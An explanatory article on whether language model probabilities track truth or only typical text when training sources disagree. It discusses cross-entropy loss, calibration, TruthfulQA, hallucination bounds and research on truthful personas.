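# Do language model predictions encode truth or only expected text when sources conflict?

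## What a language model predicts, and where truth could enter

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers make one by training a neural network on a corpus, a very large collection of documents. People wrote most of those documents, and people contradict each other, so machine learning researchers and philosophers of language disagree about what the model's probabilities reflect. Some hold that they encode only how a text of this kind usually continues. Others hold that a system cannot predict text very well without tracking truth to some degree, so it comes to track truth as a by-product of learning to predict. A third view is that a sentence's meaning lies in how people use it. Since a corpus records use, the contrast between "truth" and "mere text" may be less sharp than it looks.

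This dispute is partly philosophical and partly about what the training procedure rewards. The training procedure is easier to describe precisely.

### Next-token prediction and its penalty

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in a text, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary of tens of thousands. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. So a model that predicts one token at a time still assigns a probability to any claim someone could write down.

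*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the example of a user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was". Strictly, the user is asking which words are likely to follow that phrase in the text people have produced, though the question seems to be about the Moon. The two questions are easy to confuse because "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both.

Training penalizes the network for giving a low probability to the token that actually came next. At each position, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. The training program adjusts the network's parameters (its billions of internal numbers) in small steps to reduce the average penalty, which is called the cross-entropy loss.

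What set of probabilities makes the loss as low as it can go? Take a single context, and let *p* be the real frequencies with which each continuation follows it and *q* the model's probabilities. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_w p(w)\log q(w) \;=\; H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy *H(p)* measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can change it. The term *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real conditional frequencies of the text. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) states this as a proposition and adds that the minimum is unique for every context that occurs. Statisticians call such a loss a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best by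 reporting the actual frequencies.

Real training falls short of the minimum, which Saunshi and colleagues attribute to imperfect optimisation, finite data and the limits of what a given network can express. A corpus also covers almost none of the possible texts, so for most contexts there is no frequency to copy. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that contexts with similar continuations get similar internal representations, so an observation in one context carries over to others. The theorem establishes what a perfect predictor does on text like its training text. It is much less informative about which regularities a real network learns when it generalises, which is the subject of much of the argument about truth.

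### One question, one hundred documents

For example, an invented corpus might contain 100 documents on why summer is warmer than winter. Claim A is the false explanation that the Earth is nearer the Sun in summer, and claim B is the true explanation that the Earth's axis is tilted.

| Source | Documents | With claim A | With claim B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 80 | 70 | 10 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
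| Textbooks | 20 | 2 | 18 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 28 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

A predictor with no information about the source minimises its loss by giving claim A, the majority view, a probability of 0.72. Its average loss on the choice between the claims is then 0.59. The average loss would rise to 3.32 if it gave the true claim a probability of 0.99, and to 1.30 if it gave A that probability.

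Suppose the context also shows what kind of document is being predicted. After a textbook-style opening, the best probability for B is 0.90, and after a forum opening, the best probability for A is 0.875. A predictor that uses these cues cuts its average penalty to 0.37, so training favours attention to the source, though whether a model thereby learns something about reliability is a separate question. The more probable claim changes with the opening, even though the fact about the Earth's axis does not. If A were the true claim and the same 100 documents existed, every figure in the table would be the same.

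Aboulalaâ writes that high probability in the distribution a model estimates "means typical, not correct". He also distinguishes the distribution from how a word is picked from it. In the neutral context, a program that always picks the most likely continuation gives A every time, while one that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities gives B 28% of the time. Many deployed systems first sharpen the distribution with a setting called temperature; a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of A from 0.72 to about 0.87. A model can therefore sometimes produce the minority claim without any change in what it has learned, so a single answer is poor evidence of which claim has the higher probability.

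Calibration can also be mistaken for truthfulness. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when the forecast is a 70 per cent chance of rain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that cross-entropy training naturally leads to calibration, and they reproduce a plot in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, is well calibrated before its reinforcement learning. But a language model forecasts which token comes next, as Aboulalaâ insists, and calibration on that event implies nothing about whether an assertion is true. The GPT-4 plot covers multiple-choice questions, where the text after a question is presumably the right letter most of the time, so predicting the text also predicts the answer. That does not hold for the hundred documents, where the predictor that gives A a probability of 0.72 is perfectly calibrated, but 72 per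 cent of the claims drawn from it are false.

### From base model to assistant

This process produces a base model, which is trained only to predict text. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, a base model continues the user's text instead of answering it. Developers then use post-training to turn the base model into an assistant. They train it to imitate good answers, and they reward answers that human raters prefer. For mathematics and code, they can also reward answers that pass an automatic check, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as suited to tasks that require factual correctness.

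In the reward stage, something besides text frequency begins to affect the model's probabilities. In the usual formulation, which Aboulalaâ sets out, the ideal result multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(*r*/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. Here *r* is the reward for the answer and β controls how close the new model must stay to the base model. If raters reward B more than A by a margin of 3β, the probability of B rises from 0.28 to about 0.89. If they favour A by the same margin, the probability of A rises from 0.72 to about 0.98. The formula favours whichever answer earns more reward, so whether post-training moves a model toward the truth depends on whether the source of the reward has access to it. Sometimes it evidently does. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some errors that base models copy from their corpus, such as common misconceptions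 and conspiracy theories.

### Where claims can conflict

The hundred documents are an example of conflict within the training text. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls the effect intra-memory conflict, in which the model's stored knowledge, or what it can recall without help from the prompt, yields different answers when the same question is phrased differently. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces these inconsistencies mainly to conflicting information in the training data.

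Later training can also conflict with what a model has already learned. If the developer trains the finished model further on 30 new documents that all make claim B, the loss has no term that marks them as a correction. They are just more text to predict, and how far they displace the old expectation depends on the details of the training. Developers can instead edit individual stored facts, but Xu and colleagues warn that such edits can make a model inconsistent with itself, and that continued training can erase other things it had learned.

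Finally, conflict can arise in use. A user may paste in a page with claim B when the model's stored knowledge favours A, or a search tool may return two pages that disagree. Two common causes of conflict between prompt and memory call for opposite remedies. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), another survey, names updated information as a prevalent cause, and in that case the prompt should get more weight. Xu and colleagues add planted misinformation, in which case memory should get more weight. A fixed rule of always favouring the prompt or always favouring memory would therefore get one of these cases wrong.

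According to Xu and colleagues, the clash between prompt and memory is the most studied of these cases, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) is a recent example. *Where Knowledge Collides* counts only two notable earlier studies of contradictions inside a model's memory. This gap is unfortunate because the difference between truth and expectation shows most clearly when the corpus contradicts itself, whereas a model that follows its prompt may simply be following instructions.

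### Three questions that run together

"Does the model think that A or B?" can mean at least three things.

The question can mean "Which continuation is more probable?" Anyone with access to the output probabilities can see the answer, which in the example depends on the opening.

The question can also be about what the model represents internally. Between input and output, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations, and some pattern in them might separate true claims from false ones even when the output favours the false one. Shanahan argued that a bare model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth of the sequences it predicts. Kalai and colleagues, however, cite work in which activations carry signals that predict factual accuracy. The loss function doesn't settle this disagreement, because it penalises only outputs, and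 the network can compute anything internally that helps to produce better ones.

The question can also be about what an assistant built on the model asserts. An assistant is a larger system than the model alone. In Shanahan's simple case, developers place the user's question after a hidden script of a conversation with a knowledgeable machine, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation. Post-training and search tools make today's assistants differ even more from the base model.

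A base model's predictions, its internal representations and the assertions of an assistant made from it can favor different claims. After the opening of a forum post, the base model may assign claim A a probability of 0.875 while some pattern in its activations marks claim B as the one that fits the rest of what it has stored. The assistant may assert B because raters rewarded that answer. Evidence about one of the three supports a conclusion about another only with an argument connecting them.

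### A test that separates truth from expectation

"True" here means corresponding to fact, so claim B is true if and only if the tilt of the Earth's axis is what makes summer warmer. Other theories define truth differently. On a coherence theory, a claim is true if it belongs to a suitably consistent system of claims, and on a consensus theory, it is true if people agree on it or would under ideal conditions. Shanahan mentions both external reality and agreement with other language-users as standards for a model's words, and argues that the bare model can apply neither. Correspondence suits this question because it allows the majority to be wrong without further argument. Coherence can still be evidence that a claim is true, whether or not it defines truth.

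Most text is right on most questions, so those questions can't be used to tell the positions apart. "Neil Armstrong" is both the expected continuation and the fact. The minority-truth test uses a question on which most text is wrong but the truth can be worked out from the rest of the corpus. For example, besides the hundred documents, the corpus might contain almanacs that put the Earth's closest approach to the Sun in early January, and thousands of reports of January heat in Australia and January snow in Canada. None of them mentions the cause of the seasons, but together they rule out claim A, since distance from the Sun would warm both hemispheres at once. A model that only matches frequencies would still give B a probability of 0.28 in a neutral context. If the model gives B a probability well above that, something other than the number of documents is affecting its prediction.

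The test must meet three conditions. First, the context must not hint at a textbook, because B would then simply be the expected continuation. Second, other text must bear on whether the claim is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes arbitrary facts, whose truth the training data leave undetermined, from systematic ones such as arithmetic. If most documents give the wrong birthday for an obscure person, the rest of the corpus probably contains nothing to correct them. Third, the other text must favour the truth over the error. A model could also infer a false claim that follows from a consistent false rule, if the other text obeys that rule.

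Comparing the right answer with each wrong answer separately can make a model seem to prefer truth when it only matches the frequency of answers in its training text. Suppose the right answer to a problem makes up half the relevant text, and ten different wrong answers split the other half equally. A model that matches these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.50 and each wrong one 0.05, so the right answer wins every pairwise comparison. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoids this problem by comparing the probability of the correct answer with the total probability of all the wrong ones that his error generator can produce. He trains small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appear once with a right solution and once with a wrong one, so frequency matching scores exactly 0.5. Some of his corpora include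 two or four wrong solutions for each right one, so correct solutions are in the minority.

Even in a well-made test, a perfect predictor would fail if the text it must predict favours A in a neutral context. The best probability for A is then 0.72, however much the model could work out about the Earth's orbit. Output probabilities can reveal truth-tracking only where training has stopped short of that optimum, or on questions that no document answers, such as whether a planet with a tilted axis and a perfectly circular orbit would have seasons. A model that prefers A may therefore still be able to tell that A is false.

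## The view that predictions encode only what text is expected

On the first of the three views, a model's preference for claim A over claim B shows only which claim a document of this kind is more likely to contain. The weaker version of this view is that a model's probabilities estimate how a text continues. The stronger version adds that nothing inside the model tracks the truth either. The two are easy to confuse, and most arguments for the view establish only the weaker version.

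### The argument from the objective

The training penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. In the example of the hundred documents, the figures would be the same if claim A were true. Training on the same documents from the same random starting point would also produce the same parameters, whichever explanation of the seasons was right, because facts can affect a model only through what people wrote.

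Much of what people write is invented, mistaken or meant to mislead. To predict such text well, a model has to continue a novel with more fiction, a horoscope with more astrology and a fraudulent prospectus with more false claims. As a model gets better at prediction, it therefore reproduces the falsehoods in its corpus more accurately when the context makes them likely.

Shanahan adds two prompts to the one about the Moon. "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" should be followed by "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" by "little star". "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer because of something that happened on the Moon, "the Shire" because of something that happens in Tolkien's fiction, and "little star" only because those are the words of the rhyme. The model predicts likely next words in all three cases, but the differences matter to its users, who would be mistaken to take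 a statement about Frodo as a fact about the real world.

### Knowing a fact and knowing which words follow

Shanahan's main example is a pair of conversations. Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. The two cases differ, even though it would be natural to say that both Bob and BOT knew. Bob understands that a person has asked him something, and he can check his answer by looking at a map, asking someone better informed or thinking it through. BOT can do none of this, and Shanahan, citing the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, adds that it has no intention to communicate.

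In discussing the bare model inside BOT, Shanahan argues that it is a category mistake to equate knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow certain words with knowing where Burundi is. His example is that someone can know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

The test shows that knowing word order is not automatically knowing a fact. It is less convincing as a guide to what a large model has learned, because a rhyme has only one continuation, while a model predicting text about Rwanda must also handle border crossings, flight routes and refugee movements, which all depend on where Burundi is. Shanahan considers a similar objection, that neural networks can approximate any computable function, so training might produce internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge. He allows that a model can encode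 knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but denies that it can have beliefs, because having beliefs requires being able to revise them in light of evidence from the world.

Shanahan also thinks that post-training makes little difference. Suppose a raw model is given the words "Boris Frump is a", about an invented politician, and is equally likely to continue with high praise or a crude insult. After training on the preferences of raters who favour neutrality, it might continue with "well-known politician". On Shanahan's account, the model is still predicting likely words, but now those that raters would approve of.

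Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects the conclusion many readers drew from this, that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and so could never have beliefs. He explains that his project, in the spirit of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, is about how people should use words, and that "LLMs do not literally have beliefs" is shorthand for a warning that "belief" is not always the appropriate word. He suggests that the word is originally used in situations like someone going over to a pot, looking to see whether it is full of water and reporting back. A bare model is very far from that situation, a chatbot is a little closer, and systems that take in images, retrieve web pages or control a robot are closer still, so the need for caution in using the word gradually lessens.

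Shanahan is therefore not a good authority for the stronger claim. Whether a system has "beliefs" is a separate question from whether any of its states track the truth. Tree rings, for example, track past rainfall, though we wouldn't say that trees have beliefs about it.

### Models as players of characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain how a chatbot can seem to have a point of view if the model only continues text. They compare the chatbot to an actor. A hidden script casts it as a helpful assistant, so the likely continuation is whatever such a character would say. They add that, unlike an actor who studies a fixed part in advance, the model produces a distribution over possible characters and narrows it as the conversation proceeds.

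They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot produces answers consistent with its earlier ones without ever choosing an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. On this account, asking which explanation of the seasons the model itself accepts may be as misguided as asking which object it chose. The model can play a forum poster who accepts A or a textbook author who accepts B, and there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM".

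A person may say something false in good faith, to deceive, or from a habit of making things up. Shanahan and colleagues think that only the last applies literally to a chatbot, but that a chatbot can play characters who do the other two. They imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. It names France, the 2018 winners, as champions because a knowledgeable person would have said so in 2018.

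They propose distinguishing these kinds of falsehood by regenerating the answer many times. Invented answers will vary widely, while errors stored in the model's parameters will come out much the same each time. A deceptive character may also be consistent within one conversation, but is likely to tell different people different things. This test is useful for detecting fabrication, but it cannot separate a stored error from a stored truth, because a model that gives claim A a probability of 0.98 will repeat A as consistently as it repeats the capital of France.

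Shanahan and colleagues limit the account to base models and say that the effect of reinforcement learning on it is unclear. They also take no position on whether a model explicitly represents the characters it plays. The account describes behaviour, so it is compatible with many explanations of how the model works internally.

### TruthfulQA and the imitation of popular errors

If models reproduce what their corpus contains, they should repeat popular misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on topics from health and law to superstition. The questions include what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot and what happens if you smash a mirror. The paper was looking for "imitative falsehoods", false answers with a high likelihood on the training text. When OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and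 123 (it is 152,643), the error was not an imitative falsehood, because the model had failed to learn multiplication.

The three researchers scored the answers themselves. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Of the model's answers, 21% were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human's. Changing the prompt had a significant effect on truthfulness but not on the share of answers that were both true and informative, which suggests that a better prompt mostly made the answers more guarded.

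Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. The smallest GPT-3 answered the question about the mirror with a true but unhelpful remark about glass reflecting light, while the largest answered that seven years of bad luck would follow. The argument from the objective implies this pattern, since a larger model fits its training text more closely, including its errors.

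Another possible explanation is that the questions exploited weaknesses in GPT-3 unrelated to imitation. Lin and colleagues tested candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote the other 380 without this filter. They point out that GPT-Neo/J showed a similar trend, although they had not filtered questions against it. As a control, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. Lin and colleagues concede that subtler weaknesses unrelated to imitation are harder to rule out.

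The trend with size has since reversed. In January 2025 Lin and colleagues released a two-choice version of the test. Their announcement, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably close to human performance. Recent base models also seem to improve with size, although they remain well below assistants of similar general ability, which the announcement attributes to post-training. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared 63 base models and found that better reasoning went with lower truthfulness below about 3.5 billion parameters and with higher truthfulness above that size. This is a single-author preprint, and its estimate of the threshold has a wide margin of error (2.9 to 13.4 billion). Size also cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was far above that threshold. Amin also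 finds that carefully selected training data lowers the threshold, which may partly explain why newer models behave differently.

Some of the scores may partly reflect the test's format. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without access to the question. One such rule is to pick the odd one out, which works because several wrong options often paraphrase each other. The two-choice version removes that shortcut. When Lin and colleagues compared the two formats, nearly all models did better with two choices, so the extra options had probably not been helping them.

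The new version also has cues. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and negation contributed most. They also cite an experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which a small language model, trained on the answers alone, reached 83%. These classifiers learned the cues from the benchmark itself, so the results do not show that an ordinary model relies on them when it takes the test. Namjoo and colleagues also acknowledge that "no" is often the right reply to a misconception. These findings do not affect the 2021 result, because in that test the models wrote their own answers and people judged them.

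A bigger difficulty is that TruthfulQA does not quite test cases where the true answer is in the minority in the training text. Lin and colleagues chose questions that people and GPT-3 were likely to get wrong, without counting how often each answer occurs in that text. Many web pages mention the seven years of bad luck from breaking a mirror in order to call it a superstition. A newer model may do well because its corpus contains more such pages, or because the questions have been public since 2021. It may also be better at recognising when a careful answer is expected. These explanations make the weaker claim compatible with almost any score, so high scores do not refute it, and the low scores of 2021 were not evidence about what the models represented internally.

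### Why a good predictor invents rare facts

The errors that models make on TruthfulQA come from errors that people wrote down. Kalai and Vempala prove that a good predictor would produce falsehoods even if every document in its corpus were true. Their example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A model that predicts such posts well will generate similar ones, and nearly all of the lunches it describes will be invented.

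In this setting, each document contains at most one such claim, and there are far more possible false claims than true ones. The claims the model has seen don't indicate which unseen claims are true. Calibration here applies to whole claims, not single tokens. The claims that a calibrated model generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability of appearing in real text.

The proof uses an estimate that goes back to the statisticians Alan Turing and I. J. Good. To estimate how likely the next document is to state a fact that is absent from the corpus, count the facts that appear exactly once and divide by the number of documents. If many facts have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up yet. A calibrated model must give these unseen facts roughly their due share of probability. But it has no way to pick them out from the unseen falsehoods, so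 nearly all of that share goes to falsehoods. With *M* for the fraction of facts seen once and *n* for the number of documents, the simplest version of the bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

$$\text{rate of false claims} \;\ge\; M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{true claims}}{\text{possible false claims}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In an invented corpus of one million lunch posts, 200,000 lunches appear exactly once, and there are a million possible false lunches for every true one. Then *M* is 0.20, the third term is 0.0003 and the last is 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 19% of its lunches wrong. A model that only repeated lunches from its corpus would get none wrong, but it would give no probability to the unseen lunches that make up about a fifth of future posts. Its miscalibration would be about 0.20, which lowers the bound to zero.

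So the theorem describes a trade-off between calibration and such errors. Kalai and Vempala stress that it does not make the errors inevitable in a finished assistant. Post-training can reduce them, but it makes the model less calibrated. The result also depends on the assumption that the unseen claims are, on average, equally likely. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without part of this assumption, the error term grows with the size of the corpus until the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion with an argument that does not depend on next-word prediction.

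This is good support for the weaker claim, because it shows that a model trained on perfect data can predict text very well and still assert falsehoods. But it has little bearing on how a model treats the two explanations of the seasons, because both appear many times in the corpus and other text counts against one of them. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that its corpus repeats, or facts that follow from rules it could learn. They also see no conflict between their theorem and the evidence that a model's activations can reveal when it is inventing facts, since even an ideally intelligent system would invent facts if its goal were predictive accuracy.

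### A goal does not limit the means

Training rewards only the prediction of text, so the best predictor reproduces falsehoods where the context makes them likely. Proponents of the stronger claim conclude from this that nothing in the model tracks truth.

The conclusion does not follow, because the loss penalises only outputs and does not determine how the network arrives at them. Suppose a forecaster is paid only to predict jury verdicts. If juries respond to evidence at all, working out whether the defendant did it will help her, even though she will sometimes have to predict that an innocent person will be convicted. Her forecast is about the verdict, but she bases it partly on a judgement about guilt. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have made this kind of argument about language models.

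An example in the role-play paper supports the reply. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer with two customers. One knows the car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to lie to each about the figure that customer doesn't know. A predictor that kept track of the real age, the real mileage and what each customer knew could get both conversations right. One that had learned only how dishonest dealers talk would sooner or later have him lie about a figure the customer could check. The expected text is clearly false when the dealer lies, yet a record of the truth helps to predict it. However, this truth holds only within the story, and the prompt supplies it. The example does not show that a model keeps any such record about the seasons.

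Shanahan says that a bare model's mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth, which seems to rule out truth-tracking altogether. His reason is that the model has no access to an external reality against which to measure its words. That is a good reason to deny that the model can check a claim, but something can track facts without checking them. Tree rings track rainfall, for example, because rain affects how the tree grows. A network could track facts in a similar way if the facts shaped its training text and the text shaped the network.

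A network might still achieve a low loss by learning only which claims go with which kinds of document. The view that predictions encode only expected text would then be true of that network, though not because of its objective. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes an experiment on a closely related question. The researchers put obviously true or false claims in the prompt as examples, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then tested models on claims where plausibility misleads, including common misconceptions and surprising truths (a day on Mercury is longer than its year). A model that had picked up only what sounds true would do badly. During pre-training, models switched back and forth between following what sounds true and following what is true. The examples in the prompt may have drawn out a distinction that a model would not otherwise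 apply, so this is not evidence about its default predictions. But the training objective was to predict text throughout, so it did not determine which of the two patterns a model would follow.

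## The view that tracking truth is a by-product of predicting text

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) use the example of an investor to illustrate that a goal does not limit the means of achieving it. The investor may care only about the return on her money, but her beliefs about firms help her earn it. Similarly, being able to tell true claims from false ones might help a network predict the next token.

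Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make the same argument in terms of evolution. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, whether or not it involves true beliefs. Humans are partly products of that process, yet they track the truth in some domains some of the time. The earlier paper quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine on why this might be so. He wrote that creatures that are always wrong in their inductions have a tendency "to die before reproducing their kind".

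The comparison is a weak reason to expect truth-tracking in a language model, however, because errors have different consequences for animals and models. An animal that misjudges the width of a ravine falls in, even if every other animal would have made the same mistake. Training penalises a model that is wrong about why summer is warm only when the next document contradicts it. If most documents contain the same error, training penalises the model for being right. Training therefore pushes a model towards truth only as far as truth helps to predict what people write.

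Levinstein and Herrmann claim only that truth-tracking in language models is a live hypothesis, and think that whether it happens is largely an empirical question. They cite models in which an organism does better by misperceiving its situation, and others in which it does better by not learning from its environment at all.

Truth could help a model predict text in at least two ways. First, one event can shape many texts. A match report, a league table and an interview with the losing manager all depend on the score, so a network that works out the score can predict all three better. Second, some authors are right more often than others. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest studying the latent variables that a model uses, meaning unstated facts that it infers to predict better. They give the example of a coin of unknown bias, where an estimate of the bias improves predictions of the next toss.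 An estimate of an author's reliability could similarly improve predictions of that author's next claim.

### What one claim reveals about the next

Suppose half of all authors are reliable and make true claims 90% of the time, while the other half make true claims only 40% of the time. Before reading anything by an author, a predictor should give the author's first claim a 0.65 chance of being true, which is the average of the two rates. If the claim turns out to be true, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the author is reliable:

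$$P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{true claim})=\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.4}=\frac{0.45}{0.65}\approx 0.69$$

The chance that the next claim is true is then 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.4, or about 0.75. If the first claim is false, the chance drops to about 0.47.

| Claims read so far | Chance that the author is reliable | Chance that the next claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.65 |
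| One true | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| One false | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Three true | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Three false | 0.005 | 0.40 |

A false claim is stronger evidence about an author's reliability here than a true one, because unreliable authors also say many true things. It takes three true claims to outweigh one false one.

A predictor that ignores both the first claim and the author's type has an average loss of 0.647 on whether the second claim is true. One that uses the first claim has a loss of 0.610, and one that knew each author's type would have a loss of 0.499. The reduction from a single claim is small, but it recurs wherever one author makes several claims, which is nearly everywhere in a corpus.

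The calculation also shows how a model could predict a true claim that most documents contradict. Suppose that, in the example of the hundred documents on the seasons, textbook authors are right about 90% of other matters and forum authors about 40%. With no other information, the best probability for the tilt of the axis (claim B) is 0.28. If the document has already made three correct claims about other subjects, the chance that it is a textbook rises from 0.20 to 0.74, and the best probability for B rises to about 0.70. The model can do this without using the document's style, though style may be an easier cue.

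To learn anything from an author's first claim, the predictor must already be able to tell whether that claim is true, but the corpus doesn't label claims as true or false. The argument therefore needs an explanation of how a network could first learn to tell them apart.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that tracking truth starts with grouping authors. No author is right about everything, but authors who tend to be right may have other things in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The paper calls such a group a truthful persona. A model that infers the persona behind a text can use it to predict the author's claims on subjects it has never seen that author discuss.

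If this is right, a model's activations should carry some information about whether its answer will be truthful before it gives one. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, with questions from TruthfulQA. A simple classifier that saw only the network's activations at the end of the question predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%, modestly better than guessing. The activations at that point do not yet contain an answer, and the researchers think they probably reflect the question's style or a false assumption in it.

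They then trained Alpaca further on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others. The two sets had no facts in common, so the model could not reuse facts from the training answers. By the researchers' own ratings, the share of truthful answers rose from 32% to 58%. Training on false answers instead cut it to 7%. Truthfulness also improved on categories of question left out of the training. Training on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement, which suggests that the gain did not come from practice at answering questions.

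Another possible explanation is that the model simply learned to say "no" more often, which raises scores on TruthfulQA. To check for this, the researchers also used 83 questions adapted from a separate collection of misconceptions. On these, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error of about ten points. Training on false answers clearly lowered it, to 31%. So there is better evidence that a model can learn a general habit of giving false answers than that it can learn a general habit of giving true ones.

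Alpaca's training data were too large and varied to show where a persona might come from, so Joshi and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true rule and a false rule. If these were addition and subtraction, applying the operator to 3 and 2 would give 5 under the true rule and 1 under the false one. Every equation began with a token naming the agent who wrote it. In one version of the data, some agents used the true rule at least 80% of the time for every operator, while others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent was truthful about some operators and not about others, so no group was generally truthful.

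The network was tested on predicting what an agent would write with an operator that the agent had never used in training. When the data contained a truthful group, the network predicted true results for agents who had been truthful about other operators and false results for agents who had not. When there was no such group, its predictions showed no clear pattern. It even predicted false results for the most truthful test agent, because the training agent most similar to that agent used the false rule for the new operator.

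Just before the network gave its result, classifiers could recover the true result in at least 92% of cases and the false one in at least 79%, whichever kind of agent the equation named. They recovered the result of an unrelated operation far less often. The network seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that matched the agent. If large models do something similar when they adopt a persona, a model that gives a false answer may also have computed the true one.

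The arithmetic experiment cannot show that the network represented which rule was true, because Joshi and colleagues chose at random which of an operator's two rules to call true. In the version with two truthful agents and two untruthful ones, swapping all the labels would have produced the same kind of data with the groups renamed. The network learned which agents belong to the same group. Real text may lack this symmetry, for example if reliable authors agree with each other while unreliable ones make unrelated mistakes. The arithmetic agents did not differ in this way, because their mistakes all followed fixed rules.

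### Whether falsehoods cluster in real text

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) removes the named agents and the cues of style. It assumes only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, which it calls the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis. If a page has described the moon landing as a hoax, a claim that the Earth is flat becomes more likely. A network that recognises the first claim as false can predict the second better.

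They looked for this pattern in documents where annotators had marked how certain each mentioned event was. Of the 71,274 mentions labelled as certain, 2.09% were labelled certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same document would both be certainly false in 0.044% of cases. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high. The rate of certainly false mentions also varied between documents by 23% more than chance would explain.

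This support is weaker than it appears. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took them from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, about a third of them on military conflicts. The labels are a bigger problem. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MAVEN-Fact*, asked annotators to judge each event from the text alone, so a certainly false event is one that did not happen according to the text. The sentence "The garrison did not surrender" would therefore contribute a false event (the surrender) even if the sentence was true. The check shows that denials cluster in the same articles, as one might expect in accounts of failed sieges and disputed attacks, but it doesn't measure how often authors make false assertions.

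The hypothesis doesn't depend on this check, because it follows from some authors being more reliable than others. With the two kinds of author in the calculation above, both of an author's first two claims are false 18.5% of the time. If the truth of each claim were independent of the others, the figure would be 12.25%. Real authors almost certainly differ in reliability, but no one has measured how strongly falsehoods cluster in a real corpus, which determines how much a network would gain from using the clustering.

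### A world of four-token sentences

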